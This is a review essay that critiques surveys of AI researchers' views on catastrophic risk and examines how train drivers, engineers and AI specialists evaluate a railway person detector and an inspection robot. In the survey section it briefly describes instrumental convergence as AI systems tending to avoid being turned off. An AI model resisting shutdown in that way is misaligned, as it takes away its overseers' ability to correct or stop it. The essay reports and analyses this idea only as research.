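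The clusters come from correlations between statements, so they show tendencies rather than two separate groups of people. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which is reasonable if they think the danger is real but exaggerated.

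Field also found that participants who knew less about AI safety were less concerned, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. He measured familiarity by asking people how well they knew four terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being turned off. Only 21% said they knew this term well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which its own table contradicts.)

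The link between knowing AI safety terms and beliefs about AI risk is weaker than Field's conclusion suggests. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.30 with the belief that we can always turn AI off, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in that belief. Its correlation with the belief that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks was only 0.09. The ten or so safety researchers may have produced much of the link, because they knew the terms and strongly rejected the idea that AI can always be turned off. Correlations among the academics alone would show whether the link holds without the safety researchers.

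Even a strong correlation would not show whether people doubt the danger because they don't know the arguments or because they disagree with them. People who find the danger plausible will read about it and learn the vocabulary, while those who don't may stop after one article. Field also did not test whether participants understood the terms. Someone can know the argument for instrumental convergence without knowing its name, or know the name and reject the argument. One participant wrote that current language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives", which sounds more like a considered objection than a gap in knowledge.

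The same data could support the opposite explanation. Participants who were more familiar with Markov random fields, an advanced topic in machine learning, were more likely to agree that human-level AI is too far away to worry about (r = 0.28). A sceptic could conclude that concern comes from not knowing enough about machine learning, and would have about as much evidence as Field has.

Field's survey included a relevant experiment. Participants read one of four randomly chosen short texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments. However, only 87 people completed this part of the survey, about 22 per text, and a few minutes of reading is no substitute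 for real familiarity. A better test would teach the concepts to a random half of the participants, check that they understood them, and ask those who were still unconcerned which step of the argument they rejected.

### Whether AI researchers have privileged knowledge of risk

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise surveys that treat researchers as having "privileged access" to the truth about AI's future. They mainly object to a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. They argue that such a question hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are and excludes other ways of thinking about risk.

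The disagreement among specialists supports part of this criticism. Field quotes the prominent researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. They cannot both be close to the truth, so working in AI is not enough to make someone's estimate reliable. But a survey that asks for probabilities can still show this disagreement if it publishes the full range of answers instead of only the median.

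O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 10% misuse. The team presents this result as a corrective to the attention extinction receives. But the question measures priorities, so a researcher could consider extinction fairly likely and still worry more about fraud next year. Field reports that in the survey the team criticises, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

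## How professional background changes an evaluation: engineers, train drivers and AI specialists

Nobody can check today what AI will do in ten years, but an engineer can watch a machine run while evaluating it. Even then, engineers from different disciplines may look for different things. When Müller predicted that AI specialists and railway experts would rate her person detector differently, she cited a single study, about packaging machines, for the general claim that experts from different disciplines can evaluate the same technical system very differently.

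### Mechanical and automation engineers

Schmidt and Müller (2023), in *Discipline differences in mental models*, recruited five mechanical engineers and five automation engineers from one company that builds packaging machines. Broadly, mechanical engineers design the moving parts and automation engineers design the controls that run them. In interviews, each engineer described how they evaluate a machine's behaviour. The researchers drew each account as a concept map, a diagram in which labelled arrows link concepts. For example, an arrow labelled "close" might link "heated jaws" to "the bag".

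The automation engineers' maps were smaller than the mechanical engineers' and consisted largely of fairly abstract functions. The mechanical engineers' maps also showed how the machine physically carries out those functions. Automation engineers concentrated on automated processes, while mechanical engineers considered both automated and mechanical ones. If a machine keeps producing badly sealed bags, for example, an automation engineer might start with the timing of the sealing step, while a mechanical engineer might also check whether the sealing jaws are worn. The study attributes the difference to the typical tasks and reasoning of each discipline.

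With only ten people from one company, the difference could also come from a few individuals or from how the company divides its work. A small map might even mean the engineer knows less about the machine. Schmidt, Rix and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Concept Mapping for Assessing Mental Models of System Functioning*, tested whether such maps reflect knowledge. They asked 58 apprentice vehicle mechanics to map two simple systems, a bicycle and road traffic, and a complex one that controls fuel temperature. Only the third-year apprentices had covered the complex system in class.

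| | Second-years, simple systems | Second-years, fuel system | Third-years, simple systems | Third-years, fuel system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Number of correct functional links | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Overlap with the reference map | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The first two rows give the number of links as a proportion of the links in a reference map that the researchers drew. Overlap is the number of links that appear in both maps divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If each map has ten links and they share five, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

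The second-year apprentices, who had not studied the fuel system, drew smaller maps of it with fewer correct links than the third-years did, but the overlap measure did not distinguish the two groups. Part of the gap in the first two rows is artificial, because the second-years' reference map had 31 links and the third-years' had 27. The third-years still made more correct links on average (15.4, compared with 11.3).

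The automation engineers may therefore have left out physical parts because they knew less about them, rather than because they considered them irrelevant. This matters when choosing evaluators because a briefing could fill a gap in knowledge but might not change what someone considers relevant. The apprentices' results only suggest this explanation for the engineers' omissions, since the apprentices built their maps from concepts the researchers supplied, while the engineers described the machine in interviews.

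The packaging study also involved no AI, and it compared how engineers think about a machine, not whether they would approve it. Two engineers can examine different parts and still reach the same verdict, for example if one looks at worn jaws and the other at the error signal they trigger. Müller's claim that *evaluations* differ substantially between disciplines therefore goes further than the study she cites for it.

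### How train drivers judge danger

More is known about how train drivers think. Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, interviewed 33 of them, all men, with between 1 and 45 years of experience. The drivers looked at 15 pictures taken from a train's perspective, showing scenes such as passengers on a platform, track workers, sheep and a fallen tree. For each picture, they rated the danger from 1 to 10, explained their rating, and described what would make the situation less or more dangerous. The researchers used still images so that drivers would have to mention the information about movement they were missing.

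The drivers made 11,741 statements about risk, an average of about 24 per driver and picture.

| Subject of the statement | Share of all statements |
|---|---|
| People | 39.8% |
| Objects and animals | 18.5% |
| Train operation, such as speed and braking | 13.6% |
| Infrastructure, such as the type of track | 9.9% |
| Environment, such as light and weather | 7.4% |
| Safety measures, such as barriers | 7.2% |
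| Consequences of a collision | 3.4% |
| Overall impression | 0.3% |

Drivers talked about what might be going on in a person's mind (7.1% of all statements) about as often as where the person was (6.9%). They were less worried about a track worker who raised a hand, because the gesture meant that the worker had seen the train and would stay clear. Someone who had their back to the train or wore a hood might not have noticed it, and a hood in bright sunshine made some drivers think of suicide. An abandoned pram received one of the highest danger ratings, 8.0, although nobody was visible. One driver explained that "where there's a pram, there's a mother", and he expected her to come running.

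These inferences sometimes contradicted the rule that people and vehicles on the tracks are in the most danger. At a level crossing, several drivers were unconcerned about a car on the rails because it would be gone before the train arrived, but worried about another car that was still some metres away and approaching. The picture with the most people, a suburban platform, received the lowest danger rating (1.9), since people normally wait on platforms.

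Müller's lay participants, by contrast, relied almost entirely on position when they explained their ratings of the person detector. She suggests that expertise may explain the difference, but the laypeople were justifying a grade for an AI, while the drivers were explaining how dangerous a scene was. The interviewers also asked the drivers to imagine how each scene could change, which invites speculation about what people will do. No laypeople answered the same questions about the same pictures. If they had, they might well have mentioned hoods and prams too, since everyone guesses at other people's intentions, and a few of Müller's lay participants did want the detector to highlight a pram.

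Müller and Schmidt point out that the number of statements is an imperfect measure of importance. A driver might mention where someone is standing just to identify the person, or leave out the train's speed because it matters in every picture. Drivers may also be too busy or tired in the cab to use all the cues they named in an interview. For most of the drivers' inferences about mental states, it is unknown whether they help predict collisions.

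The drivers made between 3 and 68 statements per picture, and the number was unrelated to their years of experience (r = −0.03). Some focused on train operation, others on the environment, and others on people's actions more than their thoughts. With this much variation, one or two talkative people in a group of five could noticeably change the average size of the group's concept maps.

### What railway professionals mean by safety

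Other railway jobs may lead to different ideas of safety. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight people recruited through ASLEF, a British train drivers' union. Three were drivers, two had designed routes, and three worked in training or union safety. The researchers ended each interview by asking for a short definition of railway safety.

The drivers in effect defined safety as "the ability to get from A to B without hitting anyone". The route designers thought "safety is when all of the rules are followed". The other three did not agree on a definition. One of them argued that closing a railway line can increase overall risk because people travel by car instead, and another would only say that safety is complicated.

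These people's definitions of safety could lead them to judge a person detector by different criteria. Someone who wants to avoid hitting anyone would concentrate on people in the train's path. Someone who thinks of safety as following rules would check the detector against its specification, which is closer to what Müller asked of her participants. Someone who also counts deaths on the roads might accept an imperfect detector if it kept trains running. So a prediction about "railway experts" may be true of drivers but not of safety engineers.

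The interviews are weak evidence that a person's job determines how they define safety. Both route designers had also driven trains, one for 20 years and the other for 30, so inexperience as drivers cannot explain their view of safety. Each group had only two or three people, so personal opinion could explain all the differences between the groups. Recruiting through a drivers' union may also have favoured people sceptical of driverless trains. The interviewees discussed automation in general and did not rate the output of any AI system.

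### Reaction times of drivers and non-drivers

Train drivers might also be better evaluators if they noticed more than laypeople do. In *When Something Is in the Way*, Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly people react to an obstacle. They tested 25 professional drivers in a train simulator and analysed the reactions of 68 non-drivers who watched videos from the same simulator online. Coloured cubes with edges of 90 or 180 cm appeared on the track 800 metres ahead, and participants pressed a button when they saw one.

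| Median reaction time in seconds | Drivers | Non-drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Small cubes | 4.91 | 4.33 |
| Large cubes | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| Low contrast | 2.54 | 2.66 |
| High contrast | 2.00 | 2.53 |

For small cubes, the drivers' median reaction time was 0.58 seconds longer than the non-drivers'. A train at 100 km/h covers about 16 metres in that extra time. But the drivers also had to operate the train, while the non-drivers only watched a video. The drivers' results for large cubes included an extra condition, driving slowly on sight, in which they reacted especially fast. Wasle and colleagues studied how size, contrast and speed affect reactions, and did not test the two groups against each other. Both groups reacted more slowly to small cubes than to large ones.

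The experiments therefore give no reason to think drivers are much better than other people at spotting an obstacle. Experience made little difference among the drivers either, with a correlation of only 0.11 between years in the job and reaction time. If drivers have an advantage as evaluators, it is probably in interpreting a scene, which a task of spotting a coloured cube cannot test.

Measurements of drivers could also help in approving driverless trains, because European rail law allows a new system to be approved by comparison with an existing one that is acceptably safe. According to Tagiew and Balaji's *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025), the human driver can serve as that existing system. They published 711 reaction measurements from 43 drivers, who seem to include the 25 in the simulator study. The data don't show how many cubes the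 drivers missed altogether, so they can't provide a human miss rate to compare with a target like safe.trAIn's, which limits the share of obstacles that a detector may miss.

Tagiew and Balaji also cite an estimate, based on accident data from one European region, that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% in all conditions. "As good as a driver" may therefore be a lower standard for avoiding collisions than it sounds. A railway needs data on drivers to set this standard, but the people who judge whether a detector meets it need not be drivers.

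### Müller's prediction

In the discussion of her detector experiments, Müller suggests that AI experts might have been more sensitive to what the AI can actually do, and that railway experts might have focused even more on danger than her lay participants did, but she offers no data for either suggestion. A limited search in October 2026 found no study in which AI specialists and railway experts rated the same outputs. XRAISE, the project behind Müller's experiments, would suit such a study, since TU Dresden's *New project* (2023) announced that the project would involve AI and railway experts from research and practice. But Müller's first experiment on AI explanations also relied on laypeople.

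The prediction about AI specialists could mean that they ignore danger when rating the detector, as the instruction intended, because they know it cannot assess danger. It could also mean that they are more lenient than laypeople when the detector misses small, blurred or partly hidden people, because they know these are difficult for detectors. Or they might be less lenient, because they know that detectors also fail on easy images and don't expect them to see as humans do. Familiarity with AI could therefore bring their ratings closer to the assigned criterion in one respect and further from it in another.

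It is also uncertain how a stronger focus on danger would change drivers' ratings. Müller measured danger by position, but drivers consider much more than that. Suppose the detector misses a child beside the track who is facing away from the train and, in another scene, a track worker at the same distance who has raised a hand. A driver might consider the first miss much worse, although both people are outside the train's path. Drivers could therefore pay more attention to danger than laypeople do and still show a smaller effect of position.

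Distance might also matter differently to drivers. Müller's participants were more lenient when the missed person was on the track but over 80 metres away. In German field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji cite, drivers noticed a person in daylight at a median distance of 240 metres. Eighty metres may seem very close to someone who is used to looking that far ahead and to the long distance a train needs to brake.

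### An experiment to test the prediction

To test the prediction, researchers could ask laypeople, train drivers and people who build image-recognition systems to rate the same sequences. Much of the material already exists, because Müller has published her images, instructions and data. She took 41 of her 50 sequences from *RailGoerl24* (2025), a dataset from a rail test centre in Görlitz.

A random half of each group would rate the detector by person detection, with an explicit instruction that every person counts equally, wherever they are. The other half would rate it by how well its output would help to prevent collisions. The main measure would be the effect of position:

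effect of position = average rating when the missed person is outside the train's path − average rating when the missed person is in it

The missed people would have to be equally far away and equally visible. The correct value is then zero under the detection instruction. It should be positive under the collision instruction, although no rule determines its size. The following invented results would support Müller's prediction.

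| Effect of position, in points | Detection instruction | Collision instruction |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 5 | 40 |
| Laypeople | 20 | 40 |
| Train drivers | 30 | 40 |

Here all three groups give danger the same weight when they are supposed to consider it, but differ in how far they set it aside when told to. If the drivers' values were 20 and 60 instead, they would follow the detection instruction as well as laypeople do but would think that position matters more for collisions. If all three groups were close to zero under the detection instruction, the effect among Müller's participants would probably have come from an unclear instruction, and clearer wording would be cheaper than hiring experts.

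If position affected ratings under the detection instruction, researchers would still not know why people depart from the criterion. Before rating, participants should therefore explain the criterion in their own words and say whether they think it is the right way to judge a detector on a train. Afterwards, the researchers could show them how much position affected their ratings and let them revise those ratings. Drivers who understood the instruction but rejected it and kept their original ratings have a different idea of the task, whereas drivers who accepted the criterion, tried to follow it and still gave lower ratings for misses on the track show a bias.

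Judging a detector less harshly for missing a hard-to-see person would be a clearer sign of bias, because neither criterion justifies it when that person is in the same position as a clearly visible one. If a group did this under both instructions, a different view of the task could not easily explain its ratings. The comparison would also show whether AI specialists are more or less lenient than laypeople about the mistakes they expect a detector to make.

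Müller's existing scenes differ in more than people's position, so she suggests using computer simulations, which could show the same figure on the track in one version and beside it in another. Some scenes should also differ in ways that matter mainly to drivers, such as which way a person is facing. A separate panel of drivers could rate the danger in each scene without seeing any AI output, so that the analysis doesn't have to treat position as the only source of danger.

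Recruiting enough experts would be difficult. The spread of the ratings in Müller's third experiment suggests that the effect of position might vary between individuals with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If so, researchers would need about 63 people per group for each instruction to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. That makes 378 people in total, including 126 drivers. Müller and Schmidt recruited 33 drivers with a union's help. With 33 people per group for each instruction, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

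If everyone rated half the sequences under each instruction, 189 participants would be enough, but the first instruction might influence how people respond to the second. The researchers should also record age and sex or recruit similar people for each group. All the drivers in the interviews were men, while about two thirds of the participants in Müller's first and third experiments were women, so in a simple comparison of two such groups, a difference between men and women could look like an effect of profession.

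### Dividing a safety argument between specialists

An organisation can also use several kinds of expert without asking each of them for an overall rating. Dario Walter, who works on safety analysis for Deutsche Bahn's long-distance trains, and Rachel Hegemann, who works in the company's data intelligence centre, wrote a white paper on Deutsche Bahn's inspection robot. Their safety argument breaks the question of whether the robot is safe enough into parts that need different knowledge.

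The project team starts the argument by assessing the consequences and risk of each railway hazard, using categories from a railway standard. If a risk is unacceptable and involves AI, the team assigns it to one of 12 clusters, which include labelling, image quality, testing and monitoring. For each cluster, the team draws a tree with a general safety claim at the top. The claim branches into narrower claims until each branch ends in a specific measure that somebody can check.

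AI knowledge becomes important in these branches. One hazard is data leakage, where information from the test images gets into the training data. The software then performs better in the test than it will on new trains. An experienced train mechanic could inspect hundreds of its results without suspecting leakage, because the mistake lies in how the developers prepared the data.

Deciding what counts as a defect requires railway knowledge. The software that Deutsche Bahn is considering would calculate an anomaly score, which measures how much an image differs from images of normal parts. A harmless stain could score as high as a torn cable. An AI specialist can test whether the score reliably separates unusual images from normal ones, but someone who knows trains has to decide which deviations are dangerous. Müller's participants faced the same gap between detecting a person and judging the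 danger, but here the team assesses the consequences of failure before it sets requirements for the AI.

Specialists also had to decide how to show that the remaining risks are acceptable. EU rail rules allow a company to follow recognised codes of practice, compare the system with an existing one, or estimate the risks directly. Deutsche Bahn and a research institute found that existing rulebooks covered only some of the AI topics, and Walter and Hegemann knew of no comparable system that had replaced human inspection. That left a direct estimate. Deutsche Bahn developed requirements for it with the institute and discussed them in an internal group of experts on safe AI.

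The company's safety department had to choose a standard for the robot's conventional software. The strict standard for railway software does not obviously apply, because the robot is neither signalling equipment nor part of a train. The department chose it anyway, because the robot regularly checks parts that matter for safety and so works rather like a sensor on the train. An AI specialist might not have thought to ask which standard to use, although the answer determines how the vendor must write and document the software.

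The white paper describes how to build a safety argument but does not test whether dividing the work this way catches more faults than a single team of AI specialists or railway engineers would. Some tasks are also hard to assign to one side. Labelling training images, for example, requires both kinds of expertise. If AI specialists label a hairline crack as a scratch, the software may learn to treat cracked parts as normal. A mechanic could recognise the crack but might not realise how much one wrong label can affect the software.
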